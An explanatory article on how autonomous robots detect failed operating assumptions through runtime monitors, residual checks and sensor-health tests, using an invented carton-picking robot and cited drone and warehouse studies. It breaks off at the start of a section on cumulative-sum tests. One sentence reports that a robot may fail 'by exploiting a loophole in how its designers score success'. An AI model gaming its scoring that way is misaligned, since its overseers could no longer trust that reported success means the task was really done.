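# How a robot can detect that its operating assumptions have failed, and then degrade safely or ask for help

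## What a robot takes for granted, and what it can do when that fails

An autonomous robot carries out a task without a person directing each movement. Factories and warehouses use such robots for work that repeats thousands of times a day. An *operating assumption* is a condition that must hold for the robot's program to be safe and do its task, such as a level floor or a clean camera lens. Runtime monitoring, also called execution monitoring, means checking these assumptions while the robot works and deciding what it should do when one fails. Much of the thinking behind it comes from aviation, where engineers had to argue for the safety of software long before robots worked alongside people.

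### The task loop and its assumptions

Nearly every robot that repeats a task runs a loop of sensing, deciding, acting and checking the result. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes one such loop in a working Amazon warehouse, where a robot packs items into the fabric bins of tall storage shelves. Stereo cameras photograph the shelf, and software estimates how much space the robot could make in each bin, then chooses an item, a bin and a way to insert the item. The arm pushes the bin's contents aside with a thin metal plank, and the robot compares the space it has made with the item's width. Conveyor belts in the gripper's jaws then eject the item, and the robot compares the gripper's opening with the item's width to check that the item has left. If either check fails, the robot keeps the item and sends it back for another attempt.

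The running example is a simpler, invented machine, a wheeled robot with an arm that takes cardboard cartons of 0.5 to 5 kg from shelves to a conveyor. Its gripper moves at up to 1 m/s, it makes 1,000 picks a shift, and it works in an aisle that people may enter.

This robot's assumptions fall into four main groups. The workspace assumptions are that the shelves stand where the map puts them and that the sensors can detect anyone who walks into the aisle. The payload assumptions include the 5 kg limit. The object-class assumption is that each item is a closed cardboard carton, because the program has no method for a sack or an open crate. The sensor-health assumption is that the cameras and the force sensor in the wrist give current and correct readings. Amazon's engineers could rely on less, since they had only approximate figures for the mass and size of an item. A person at the start of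 their line enforces the object-class assumption by checking each item for damage and keeping out liquids.

Some of these conditions are not written down. *Assumption Monitoring Using Runtime Verification for UAV Temporal Task Plan Executions* (Zudaire, Gorostiaga and colleagues, 2021) separates explicit assumptions, which appear in the planner's model, from implicit ones, which do not. In the paper, a drone photographs a search area region by region. The planner's model includes the assumption that each photograph arrives before the drone leaves the region, but not the assumption that the drone flies level enough for the picture to cover the whole region. Similarly, the carton robot's planner may contain a rule that a gripper closed to the right width is holding a carton, but nothing about the cardboard being dry enough to bear its own weight.

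### Faults, violations and failures

A *fault* is a part that breaks. An *assumption violation* is a condition that has stopped holding, and in the pure case every part of the robot works exactly as its makers intended, but in the wrong conditions. A *task failure* is a job left undone or done badly. (A broken sensor on which the program depends is a fault and a violation at once.) Each can occur without the others:

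- One of the robot's two shelf cameras dies, but the program needs only one. This is a fault. No assumption has failed, and the carton arrives.
- A carton weighs 6 kg. Nothing is broken and the grip happens to hold, so the carton arrives in this case too, although the robot was outside its limits throughout.
- A dry, closed 3 kg carton slips because the grasp was a centimetre off. Every part was sound and every assumption held. The program is simply not perfect.

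Failures can also compound, as they did on a Boeing 777 that left Perth in August 2005. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), in *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, Western Australia* (2007), reported that an accelerometer in the unit supplying motion data to the autopilot had failed in June 2001. When another one failed during the climb, the aircraft pitched up, its indicated airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots, and the display showed it nearing its overspeed and stall limits at the same time. The crew flew it back to Perth. The computer scientist John Rushby, in *Runtime Certification* (2008), points to the unit's restart logic and writes that the algorithm assumed at most one accelerometer would be faulty, which was no longer true after the second failure. A NASA analysis, *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*, adds that the software let through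 readings from an accelerometer already known to be faulty, and that testing had never caught this flaw, which had been present since the original version.

### Why violated assumptions matter most

Rushby's paper generalizes from cases like this. Developers of flight-critical software test their code against its requirements so thoroughly that the code seldom departs from them, and accidents have become rare under the conditions the designers anticipated. But this testing cannot catch mistakes in the requirements themselves or in the assumptions about the world behind them. Rushby therefore expected violated assumptions to be the primary source of failure in certified software. Some would be oversights, some would come from circumstances nobody anticipated, and others would result from software ageing, in which the program stays the same while its surroundings change. For example, a picking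 robot's software can become outdated overnight if a carton supplier switches to glossy shrink-wrap.

He writes the safety case for a system as a theorem:

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

A proof shows that the requirement R follows from the design S and the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ. For the carton robot, A₁ might be "the carton weighs at most 5 kg" and R "no carton falls". If a 7 kg carton turns up, the proof is still valid, but it no longer guarantees R because A₁ is false. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues make the same point about robots with learned components, whose designers must make assumptions about how those components behave on new inputs. They propose computing, while the system runs, how confident one can be that each assumption still holds.

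A violated assumption need not cause trouble at once. Rushby notes that the assumption may not matter for the job in progress, as with the 6 kg carton that arrived safely, and that the right response may be only to log the violation.

Rushby argued from experience and a few incidents, without a count. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* later supplied something close to a count, covering 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023, nine in ten of them in aerospace. In 40% of the incidents, code was missing, mostly for situations that nobody had provided for, while fewer than one in five were due to ordinary programming mistakes. Prokop attributed 16% to "unknown-unknowns", things the project could not reasonably have found out in advance. This is fair support for Rushby, but not proof. The classification is subjective and made in hindsight, as Prokop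 says, and "missing code" is not quite the same as "violated assumption". It probably undercounts broken assumptions in places. For example, the confusion of metric and imperial units that destroyed the Mars Climate Orbiter is classified as a data error, but it was surely a broken assumption too. Few warehouse robots are tested nearly as thoroughly as flight software, so ordinary bugs should make up a larger share of their failures.

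### What can happen next

In *Execution Monitoring for Long-Term Autonomous Mobile Robots in Outdoor Scenarios*, Bohne and Kisliuk (2023) describe three possible outcomes when something goes wrong for a farm robot that inspects plants. The robot may recognise the problem and solve it, which they call a contingency. It may recognise the problem, fail to solve it and call an operator, which they call a catastrophe, although for most purposes this is a fairly good result. Or it may not recognise the problem, in which case it can neither solve it nor tell anyone.

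Their battery example shows how a low charge can lead to different outcomes. If the robot can't reach the next planned stop but can get home, it drives back, recharges and resumes its plan. If it can't get home, it reports this to the operator and shuts down. A robot that doesn't check its battery keeps driving until it runs out of charge in a field. Bohne and Kisliuk remark that crude remedies, such as waiting a little, restarting a component or trying again, succeed surprisingly often.

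The unrecognised problem is a *silent failure*, which neither the robot nor its user notices when it happens. Prokop uses "fail-silent" to mean nearly the opposite, a computer that stops producing output, which a simple timer can detect. Only 15% of the incidents were of that kind, and in the other 85% the software kept running and produced wrong output. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a literature review, describes the danger as a loop in which perception, planning and control all keep running on wrong assumptions. To an observer, the robot seems to be working normally.

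Monitoring has to reduce silent failures before any other outcome, because every remedy depends on somebody or something noticing the problem. Even if the robot cannot fix a problem once it is noticed, the robot can stop and a person can come to help. A silent failure also repeats. If a knock moves the carton robot's camera at pick 200 and nobody finds out until the end of the shift, the remaining 800 picks are suspect. People may also act on the false result. In the drone example of Zudaire and colleagues, searchers could conclude that a missing person is not in an area that the camera never fully covered.

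The Amazon figures show how much depends on whether the robot notices a problem. Over 100,000 attempts, the robot succeeded in 85.86%. In another 9.31% it failed to place the item but kept hold of it for a later try, and in 3.77% something fell to the floor. At that drop rate, the carton robot would drop about 38 cartons a shift. According to Hudson and colleagues, the drops and the harmless misses have broadly similar root causes, but before a drop the robot usually does not detect the lack of space or the bad insertion, and carries on. One soft toy in a plastic bag caught on the edge of the bin, sagged and slid down the outside, and it was too soft for the force sensing to register. In other cases the robot detects the problem and still drops the item. When it detects that an elastic band still overlaps the opening of a bin, it goes ahead anyway, because 60% of those attempts succeed. Problems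 with the bands accounted for 19% of the drops.

*RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) tested a camera-based monitor on a real two-armed robot packing reels into a tote. In 40 trials there were 18 failures, of which the monitor detected 15 and missed three. The robot recovered from 13 of the 15 detected failures. Calling a person would have helped with the other two, but the system had only preset recovery routines.

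Bohne and Kisliuk's own results look better, with an average of 96% correct responses over ten simulated runs of five hours each. But they injected only problems they had already built monitors for, and they have not yet reported a field test.

### The vocabulary of alarms

A *monitor* is a program or device that watches the running robot and raises an alarm when a condition appears to fail. It can raise a *false alarm* on a sound run, or make a *missed detection* by raising no alarm on a failing one. Suppose 20 of the carton robot's 1,000 picks go wrong. A monitor that detects failures at the rate Ajith and colleagues measured, 15 in 18, would catch about 17 and miss three. If it also raised an alarm on 1% of the 980 sound picks, it would add about ten needless stops, more than a third of all its alarms. Ajith and colleagues saw no false alarms in their 40 trials, which is encouraging but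 weak evidence. A monitor with a 7% chance of a false alarm per trial would still get through 40 trials without one about one time in twenty, and on the carton robot it would cause nearly 70 needless stops a shift.

*Detection delay* is the time between a condition failing and the alarm. The monitor in the reel-packing trial takes 180 to 200 milliseconds to process each set of images. In that time a gripper moving at 1 m/s travels 18 to 20 cm, which is harmless over an empty conveyor but dangerous near a person's hand. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other AI systems with bodies, treats detection as ineffective if the response comes too late for safe intervention. It also lists ways monitors can fail, including stale information and so many alerts that people start ignoring them.

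After an alarm, the robot can switch to a fallback or request help. A *fallback* is a simpler behaviour that takes over when the normal one is no longer reliable, such as lowering the carton onto the nearest free shelf and halting the arm. A *help request* is a message asking a person for a decision, guidance or a takeover. Amazon says that its Vulcan robot, which handles about 75% of the item types in its warehouses, can identify an item it can't move and ask a human colleague to step in. Aaron Parness, Amazon's director of applied science, says in RetailWire's *Amazon's Warehouse Robot Gains Human-Like Sense of Touch* that when older industrial robots met unexpected contact, they would either make an emergency stop or smash through it, and often had no means of sensing that they had hit anything.

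### The case nobody foresaw

All of this is easiest when somebody has thought of the problem beforehand. An engineer who knows that cartons may be too heavy can write a check on the force sensor, and one who knows that grasps slip can collect recordings of slips and train a monitor on them. Nobody knows to write a check or collect recordings for a condition they haven't foreseen. Recording even foreseen failures takes a lot of effort, and the number of recordings matters a great deal. The monitor built by Ajith and colleagues detected failures with an average precision of 46% when it had 52 labelled recordings and 72% when it had 100. Average precision would be 100% if the monitor ranked every real failure above every moment of normal operation.

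Knowing the assumption does not always help either. Rushby doubts that direct monitoring could have saved the Boeing, because it is not always feasible to tell that a component is faulty. He suggests instead recording how a system behaves during testing and raising an alarm whenever it departs from that pattern. This doesn't require a list of possible dangers, but an unusual reading may come from an untested situation rather than a fault. In 1997 the display system of an American Airlines Airbus received a roll rate of more than 40 degrees a second, rejected it as implausible and reset itself. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, and the screens went blank while the pilots were trying to recover it.

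The carton robot can also fail in a more ordinary way. Someone in the packing room accidentally tapes two 2 kg cartons together, and when the robot grips one, it lifts both. The wrist sensor reads 4 kg, well under the limit, and the camera detects a closed cardboard carton in the gripper, so the arm swings out over the aisle at 1 m/s with the second carton hanging from the first.

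## Listing the assumptions and turning them into checks

The robot that lifted two cartons taped together passed its checks on weight and object type because nobody had listed the assumption that the gripper holds one carton at a time. Once that assumption is listed, it is simple to check. If the warehouse's records list the carton at 2 kg and the wrist sensor measures 4 kg, something is wrong. Finding the assumption is harder than writing the check, and a good way to find it is to go through the program part by part and list what must be true of the world for each part to work.

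### What the planner guarantees

In the drone study by Zudaire and colleagues, software generates the flight plan from a simplified model that divides the search area into a grid of cells. The plan guarantees that the drone will find the missing person or visit every cell if three explicit assumptions hold. A command to fly to a cell must eventually bring the drone there. The drone must not turn up in a different cell on the way. Whenever the drone checks a cell for a person, a correct answer must arrive before it leaves.

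The searchers, however, care about the ground and not the grid. The full argument is a chain:

real conditions ⇒ model's assumptions ⇒ model's goal ⇒ real goal

The planning software guarantees only the middle link. The real conditions and the two outer links are the implicit assumptions, which an engineer has to work out by hand. For the drone, they include that the camera covers a wide enough area and that the flight controller holds position accurately enough. For the carton robot, the last link might be that when the gripper has opened over the conveyor, it has left a carton there.

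Gorostiaga, Zudaire and colleagues, in *Assumption Monitoring of Temporal Task Planning Using Stream Runtime Verification*, define a silent mission failure in terms of this chain. The drone misses its real goal, but a real condition has also failed, so the guarantee is not broken and the user cannot tell whether the mission succeeded.

### A rule for one photograph

The drone flies at 8.5 m over cells measuring 4 m by 4 m. A photograph counts only if all of these hold while the camera is working:

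distance to target < 1 m, altitude > 8 m, |roll| < 0.0523, |pitch| < 0.0523

Roll and pitch are the sideways and forward tilt, measured in radians, and the limit works out to 3 degrees. If the camera is fixed to the drone's body, a tilt of 3 degrees moves the centre of the picture by 8.5 m × tan 3°, or about 45 cm. A tilt of 10 degrees moves it by 1.5 m, which could leave a strip of the cell out of the picture. The monitor smooths the readings so one noisy value does not count as a violation. It keeps checking from the request until the answer because a cheap camera may need several seconds to take a sharp image. The rule is stricter than necessary, since a picture taken at 4 degrees might still cover the cell.

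Even a rule this short is easy to get wrong. The simplified version by Zudaire and colleagues compares roll and pitch with the limit without removing the sign, so a drone tilted 10 degrees fails the check in one direction but passes in the other. The fuller version by Gorostiaga and colleagues corrects this, but it sets the altitude limit at 0 m, which almost any drone in the air would satisfy. Whoever writes a check should try it with values on both sides of every limit.

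Both groups wrote their rules in a language for *stream runtime verification*. An engineer declares input streams, such as position readings and camera events, and defines output streams by formulas over their present and past values. A compiler turns the formulas into a monitor. The engineer can calculate in advance how much memory the monitor will need, however long the flight lasts, which matters on a small onboard computer. The outputs can also be quantities. A second rule in the drone study measures how far the drone has strayed inside a no-fly zone, so the log distinguishes an intrusion of 10 cm from one of 100 m.

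### Log, intervene or change the plan

The simplest use of such a monitor is to log violations for people to read afterwards. Zudaire and colleagues flew this version on a real Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small quadcopter, over 116 cells. The monitor found violations and used at most 13.4 MB of memory. With a log like this, searchers know which cells are still in doubt.

In the second use, the monitor acts during the flight. It simulates the aircraft's path ahead, and if that path passes too far from the target, the monitor requests a new route or sends the aircraft home. It also adjusts the airspeed to make up for wind, which the route planner does not account for. In the third use, the monitor passes its forecast to the plan. If the aircraft narrowly misses a location, it tries again. If it is going to miss the location completely, it skips to the next one, and if it drifts too far off course,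 it abandons the mission and lands.

Zudaire and colleagues tested the second and third uses only in a simulator, with a fixed-wing aircraft patrolling three locations in rising wind. In one run, the predicted miss distance grew to over 100 m, and the monitor requested new routes until one reached the target. Later the wind became too strong, and the monitor sent the aircraft home. In the other run, the aircraft skipped a location that lay into a heavy headwind, then drifted too far and abandoned the mission. These runs show that the mechanism works, but neither paper reports how often the monitors missed a violation or raised a false alarm.

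Schirmer (2025), in *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, later used a related language, RTLola, to monitor drones' flight paths and the boundaries of their permitted airspace, and found the monitors effective in flight tests. He also describes the trade-off robot builders face in choosing where to run a monitor. A monitor on the robot's own computer can access internal data and shares its clock, whereas one on a separate computer keeps working if the robot's computer crashes, but gets less information and is harder to synchronise.

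### From violations to a forecast

A violated assumption may do no harm, as the 6 kg carton showed, so a robot that stopped at every violation would stop too often. Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, instead use violations to predict whether the robot will still finish its task in time. The method has five steps:

1. Engineers list what each of the robot's decision-making algorithms assumes about its inputs and its outputs. For each assumption they write an *alignment checker*, a small program that measures how well it holds.
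2. They add a few *progress checkers*, which measure how the task is going, such as the robot's average speed. These can reveal trouble from assumptions that nobody listed.
3. While the robot works, the software gathers the results into a list of numbers called a feature vector. It smooths each alignment value by adding 0.3 times the old value to 0.7 times the latest reading. If 1 means "violated", a single false reading counts as 0.7, then 0.21, then 0.06.
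4. The software finds the most similar feature vectors in recordings of past runs, its *nearest neighbours*. Each neighbour supplies a slowdown factor: the time the robot really needed from that point on, divided by the time the planner had expected.
5. For each neighbour, the software multiplies the planner's current estimate of the remaining time by the slowdown factor and adds the time already spent. It then compares the total with a performance standard, here a time limit. Closer neighbours count for more, and the weighted share that meets the limit is the predicted chance of success.

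Suppose the carton robot has 300 seconds to clear a shelf. It has used 100, and the planner expects another 120. Three neighbours have slowdown factors of 1, 1.5 and 2, and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Multiplying the remaining 120 seconds by each factor gives predicted totals of 220, 280 and 340 seconds. The first two are within the limit, and their weights add up to a predicted chance of success of 0.8. The engineers decide in advance how low this chance may fall before the robot gives up or calls someone.

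Cao and colleagues tested the method in three settings. In the first, a simulated robot had to drive through a maze to its charger while the researchers degraded its camera image and altered its wheels. The time limit was 60 to 300 seconds, depending on the maze. They ran 41 simulations in each of four mazes, two for training and two for testing. The robot took longer when the checkers detected more violations per unit of time, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89.

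In the second setting, a simulated robot planned its way through a grid maze using a description of the maze that was often wrong. The description had at most one kind of error in the training runs and two in the test runs, so the test cases were harder. In the third, a real Sawyer robot arm had 300 seconds to arrange nine blocks on a table. There were 30 training trials and 30 test trials, with altered camera settings in two-thirds of them.

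In all three settings, the forecasts separated successes from failures well by halfway through the allotted time. They did so sooner in the first and third, where an overhead camera covered the whole scene from the start. The alignment checkers were clearly better than the progress checkers early on.

### Changing the conditions in mid-task

The researchers also changed the conditions partway through the task in six single runs. When they added camera noise to the driving robot after 60 seconds, the forecast based on alignment checkers fell at once, but the one based on progress checkers fell later because the robot's good start still raised it. When they altered the colours and brightness of the Sawyer arm's camera after 54 seconds, every version of the forecast fell quickly. Both changes resembled conditions in the training runs.

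The forecasts did worse on new kinds of problems. In another run, the researchers altered the wheels so badly that the robot drove in circles. The checkers detected the violation, but no training run had included such severe damage, and the forecast continued to overestimate the robot's performance for a long time. In the grid maze, extra walls appeared after 15 steps, and a checker detected them one step later. The alignment forecast dipped, then recovered because the robot was still getting closer to its goal. From step 29, the robot frequently ran into walls. None of the alignment checkers tested for collisions, and the forecast did not respond until step 36. A progress checker that counted collisions responded much sooner.

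In the last case, a person moved each block just before the Sawyer arm could grasp it. The engineers had written a checker for changes in the scene, but it did not work properly, and the forecast from the alignment checkers remained favourable throughout. The forecasts that included progress checkers predicted failure after 30 to 40 seconds. Six runs are too few to estimate any rates, but they are a good reason to add a few crude measures of progress to any list of assumptions. On the carton robot, the number of picks per hour and the share of repeated grasps would take almost no effort to record.

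The alignment checkers take much more work to write. In the first setting, the robot's own algorithms took about 1,100 lines of code and the tracking took more than 2,700. Cao and colleagues found that checkers for the sensors alone gave good forecasts there with much less work, though they warn that other robots may need a different selection. They expect to recover some of the effort through work saved later, as often happens with tests in ordinary programming. It is harder to find someone who understands every algorithm well enough to list its assumptions, especially when a company has bought half of them ready-made. Cao and colleagues suggest that common robot software should come with a list of its assumptions or suitable checkers.

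### The carton robot's list

The table below lists eight of the carton robot's assumptions. The limits are examples, and a real team would derive its own from its hardware and tests.

| Assumption | Measurable sign | Limit | Time until dangerous | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is near the moving arm | Distance from gripper to nearest person | At least 2 m at full speed | Under 1 second | Slow down, then stop |
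| The carton is not too heavy | Force at the wrist after a 2 cm lift | 5 kg | 1–2 seconds, once the arm swings out | Put it back and report it |
| The gripper holds one carton | Measured weight minus recorded weight | 0.3 kg either way | 1–2 seconds, once the arm swings out | Put it back and call a person |
| The item is a closed carton | Camera classification and gripper width | Both match the order | At the lift | Leave it and take the next item |
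| The shelf is where the map puts it | Gap between measured and mapped edge | 2 cm | At the next reach, a few seconds | Measure again, then replan |
| The camera images are current | Age of the newest image | 0.2 seconds | At once: 20 cm of travel at 1 m/s | Halt the arm until images return |
| The camera has not shifted | Position of a fixed marker in the image | 5 mm | No immediate danger, but later picks are suspect | Recalibrate and recheck recent picks |
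| The carton's base will hold | None directly; sag during a trial lift | 1 cm in 1 second | Without warning | Lower it and call a person |

The fourth column determines how each check has to run. If a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s while the gripper moves towards them at 1 m/s, they close a 2 m gap in less than 0.8 seconds, so the check for people must run continuously on fast, dependable hardware. The robot can check the camera marker less often. If it does so every 50 picks, a knock to the camera puts at most 50 picks in doubt, compared with 800 in the earlier example.

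The robot can't directly check the assumption in the last row, because none of its sensors can measure the strength of a cardboard base. Cao and colleagues had a similar problem with the Sawyer arm's camera calibration, which they left unchecked because a bad calibration was too hard to detect in real time. The carton robot's engineers have three options.

A robot can check a hidden condition through a *proxy*, something measurable that tends to go with it. For example, it can test whether a carton's base will support the load by lifting the carton 2 cm, holding it for a second and measuring how far the base sags. The one-second holds add up to about 17 minutes over 1,000 picks. The test can also miss a weak base, because a damp one may stay intact for the first second and tear in the third.

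Designers can rely on a *procedure*, such as keeping the cartons dry and having someone reject damaged ones on arrival, much as a person does at the start of Amazon's line. This takes none of the robot's time, but the robot cannot detect when somebody skips the inspection.

Or they can *narrow the task*, so that a torn carton does less harm. The robot might refuse cartons over 3 kg, or never carry any carton across the aisle while a person is there. People then have to move the heavier cartons, or the robot has to wait for the aisle to clear.

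The rule about the aisle should come first, because it protects people even if the trial lift and the inspection both fail. The trial lift then mainly protects goods, and the warehouse can decide whether that is worth 17 minutes a shift.

### The objection that the list never ends

The list of eight rows is manageable but incomplete. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) argues that a sophisticated robot depends on a very large number of assumptions, and that the programs to check them could easily need more computing than the task itself. Designers also cannot know in advance which assumptions will matter. A robot may succeed by luck after an assumption fails, and it may fail while all of them hold, for instance by exploiting a loophole in how its designers score success.

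Their alternative, *factorized machine self-confidence*, scores the whole decision process on five factors: whether the robot's goal matches what the user wants, whether its model fits the world, whether its planning method is good enough, whether the likely outcomes are acceptable, and how well it has done on similar tasks before. Israelsen and colleagues have worked out two of these in detail, the planning method and the likely outcomes.

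For the planning method, the software compares the results with those of a trusted planner. For the outcomes, it simulates the task many times and compares each result with a minimum that a person has set. Let G be the average amount by which results exceed the minimum, counting zero for runs that fall short, and let L be the average shortfall, counting zero for runs that succeed. The basic score is

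(G − L) / (G + L)

which runs from −1 for certain failure to 1 for certain success. If half the runs end 25 points above the minimum and half end 5 points below it, G is 12.5, L is 2.5 and the score is 0.67.

The score can help people decide when to use a robot. Israelsen and colleagues describe an experiment in which 255 online participants chose whether to send a simulated delivery truck through a road network where a gang might intercept it. Participants who received reports on both factors completed more deliveries on average than the others.

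However, a single score can be misleading about safety. Suppose 99% of the carton robot's picks end 1 point above the minimum, and the other 1% drop a carton near someone and end 20 points below it. Then G is 0.99, L is 0.20 and the score is 0.66, almost the same as in the previous example, where the robot fails half the time but only by a little. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this kind of ambiguity and suggest, among other remedies, scoring different outcomes separately.

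The method also depends on assumptions. Its simulations use the robot's own model, and if that model contains only single cartons, 10,000 simulated picks will not produce one taped pair. The software can recalculate the score when real events are very unlikely under the model, but this helps only if the sensors detect those events. Israelsen and colleagues assume that perception works, and most rows of the carton robot's table depend on it. They concede that an autonomous system can at best detect what its designers built it to look for, and they present their method as a complement to explicit checks. Their objection is still a good reason to keep the list short. The conditions that can injure someone need explicit checks, but a few measures of progress or outcome may be enough for many of the others.

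### Letting an agent write the checks

Software might also reduce the work by writing the checks itself. In *iAm.md*, Guarino, Musumeci and colleagues (2026) tested a language-model agent that writes and runs programs for a simulated TIAGo, a robot with wheels and one arm like the carton robot. Before acting, the agent compares the request with the objects in the scene, the robot's abilities and the software running on it. If something necessary is missing, the agent reports that it cannot proceed. If a program fails, the agent revises the program and its checks.

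iAm.md is a plain-text file that describes the robot. Software generates it once for each installation from the robot's design files and running programs, and marks anything it cannot establish as "unknown". The file also distinguishes a command's success from its physical result. A success report from the gripper means only that its fingers moved as commanded, within tolerance. The file marks whether the gripper still holds the object as unknown, because this robot has no sensor to detect it. An engineer could usefully add a column of unknowns to any list of assumptions.

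Guarino and colleagues measured what the file contributes by giving the same agent the same job with and without it. The agent, running on gpt-5.6-sol, had 110 minutes to build a tool that would pick up a drink can and place it on a sofa. The researchers accepted a tool only if it used the robot's depth data and completed the task unattended after a simulator reset. With the file, the agent produced a working tool in 50.4 minutes, and four of its ten grasp attempts succeeded. Without the file, it ran out of time after 19 failed grasps and used more than twice as much input text.

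They then asked the agent with the file to move a cube to the other side of a table. It kept the tool from the first task, including the checks it had added after earlier failures, and the new plan passed its first verification. This took 94.5 minutes, longer than building the original tool, and required 49 edits to the program.

Guarino and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the difference between conditions could be partly luck. They measured whether the agent completed the task, but did not measure how many violated assumptions its checks would catch or how many false alarms they would raise. Before the agent controls a physical robot, they plan to add an independent safety layer that validates each movement.

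## Checking sensors, payload and workspace against physical models

Several checks in the carton robot's table compare a measurement with a value that physics predicts. Gravity pulls on a 2 kg carton with about 20 N, so if the wrist sensor reads 39 N, either the carton is too heavy or the sensor is wrong. Engineers call the difference between prediction and measurement a *residual*. The residual stays close to zero while the model and the sensors are right, but it is rarely exactly zero because sensors are noisy and models are approximate. Each check therefore needs a limit on the size of the residual.

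A large residual shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the fault. De Luca's *Detection and isolation of robot actuation faults (and collisions)* distinguishes *detection* (recognising that there is a malfunction) from *isolation* (working out which one it is). The carton robot can stop its arm after detection alone, but it needs isolation to choose between cleaning a lens, putting a carton back and calling someone.

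### Old, frozen and impossible readings

A residual is useful only if the reading behind it is current, so the simplest sensor check measures the age of the newest reading. Chandra, Thareja and George (2026), in *AVD*, designed such a check for a remotely steered wheelchair. The main computer sends a signal ten times a second to a separate safety controller. If no signal arrives for 500 ms, or five signals in a row, the safety controller cuts the drive, and it applies the brake a second later. At the planned top speed of 2 km/h, the wheelchair would travel 28 cm before the drive cut out. The carton robot's gripper would travel 50 cm in the same 500 ms, so its table allows only 0.2 seconds.

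Chandra and colleagues have not yet tested this response, but a fault in their small prototype shows why it could be useful. On rough ground, vibration kept breaking the connection to the tilt sensor. The logger received only 41 of the 100 readings it expected, with one gap of 2.06 seconds, while the cameras and laser scanner kept working normally. A limit of 0.5 seconds would have detected that gap. But gaps in the other runs were as long as 0.62 seconds, so the same limit might also have raised false alarms.

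Frozen data are harder to detect because readings keep arriving. A crashed camera driver may keep sending its last image with a new time stamp, so every copy will pass the age check. Real images contain noise, so two that match in every pixel are suspicious. Motion gives a stronger test. If the wheels have turned far enough to move the robot 10 cm, the view must have changed.

A range check rejects physically impossible readings, such as a carton weighing −3 kg. The limits have to come from physics rather than typical values, or the robot will discard true readings in an emergency, as the Airbus display did when it rejected a real roll rate. Slowing down after rejecting a reading is also safer than carrying on as if the reading had never arrived.

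### Dirty lenses and covered scanners

A dirty sensor may pass all of these checks. Chandra and colleagues took 2,025 scans under different conditions with a lidar, a scanner that measures distances with a laser, and counted the valid distance measurements in the forward 60 degrees. Compared with clean conditions, the scanner kept 95.9% of its valid measurements in water mist, 92.6% in airborne dust and 76.6% with a thin film over its opening. No scan lost the forward view completely. A partly covered scanner therefore still delivers plausible scans with about a quarter of the forward points missing, and a program that only checks whether scans arrive will not detect the loss.

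The robot could raise an alarm when the share of valid measurements falls, but the objects in view also affect that share. With crinkled foil in front of the scanner, the share was only 63.9% of its level with no obstacle, so a low value could mean a dirty cover or a shiny load. The carton robot could tell these causes apart by scanning the same bare wall at the start of every shift. The percentages are rough because the researchers used one scanner in one room, and the mix of objects and distances differed between conditions.

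For cameras, Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, trained a neural network to estimate the severity of twelve kinds of degradation from a single image. They include fog, glare, blur and a blocked lens. The monitor combines the severities, each between 0 and 1, into a health score:

H = (1 − s₁)^w₁ × (1 − s₂)^w₂ × … × (1 − s₁₂)^w₁₂

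The weights w make some problems count more than others. A blocked lens has a weight of 1.84 and image compression 0.76. At a severity of 0.25, a blocked lens alone lowers the score to 0.59, which Aher classes as critical, while compression alone lowers it only to 0.80. Because the scores are multiplied, one severe problem that an average would hide can pull the result down even if everything else is fine.

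Aher then applied twelve kinds of degradation to street images, making each steadily worse. Seven of them caused a standard object detector to lose 20% of its accuracy, and in all seven the monitor gave a warning before that point. The average lead was 0.47 on the severity scale, ranging from 0.1 for motion blur to 0.9 for compression. Because the lead is measured in severity rather than time, the monitor would give plenty of warning if a lens gathered dust over a week, but almost none if mud splashed onto it.

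With the other five degradations, the detector never lost 20% of its accuracy, but the monitor still gave a warning. On a working robot, some of those warnings would cause needless slowdowns. The monitor also identified fog, rain and snow in real photographs with a balanced accuracy of 84.2%, although it was trained only on artificial degradations. The twelve degradations do not include dead pixels or misaligned lenses.

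A monitor that looks for fewer kinds of problems can raise fewer false alarms. The monitor in Ma, Yan and Wu's *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (2026) looks only for lens coverings that remove the image's texture and for abrupt changes in scene brightness. It raised no false alarms in 9.09 hours of video, though that is barely more than one shift. On a public set of camera-tampering videos, it detected 66.7% of the events it was designed for and 1.6% of the others, so anyone installing it needs to know exactly which problems it covers.

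### Is the difference larger than it should be?

The robot's own motion provides another prediction. Suppose the carton robot has driven 3 m along the aisle. It can work out from its wheels where the lidar should find the corner of the next shelf. In the theory of estimation, the difference between the measured and predicted positions is called the *innovation*. A difference of 5 cm may be alarming or normal, depending on how accurate the prediction and the sensor are, so the test takes this into account:

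d² = νᵀ S⁻¹ ν

Here ν is the innovation, a pair of numbers giving the errors along and across the aisle. S is the covariance matrix, which describes how large these errors usually are and whether they tend to vary together. If the errors follow a normal distribution and S is correct, d² follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, and 95% of valid readings give a value below 5.99.

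Suppose the errors are independent, with standard deviations of 2 cm along the aisle and 1 cm across it. The lidar finds the corner 5 cm too far along and 1 cm to one side. Then

d² = (5/2)² + (1/1)² = 7.25

which is over the limit. If the robot had just made a sharp turn, its prediction would be less certain. With standard deviations of 3 cm and 2 cm, the same reading would give 3.03 and pass.

Even when a sensor is working correctly, one reading in twenty gives a d² above 5.99. At ten readings a second, that means a false alarm every two seconds on average, so a practical monitor needs a higher limit or several large values in a row before it raises an alarm. The test also relies on S, the robot's estimate of its uncertainty. If the software makes S too large, d² can stay small even when the sensor is wrong.

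### Adding up small errors

A slow drift can pass the innovation test at every reading. For example, the zero point of a force sensor may creep as the sensor warms up. After each delivery, the carton robot's empty gripper should read 0 kg once the software has subtracted the gripper's own weight. If the readings normally scatter with a standard deviation of 0.1 kg and the zero point has crept up by 0.1 kg, no single reading looks odd, but the drift has already used up a third of the 0.3 kg tolerance in the robot's weight check.

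The *cumulative-sum test* adds up such errors from one reading to the next:

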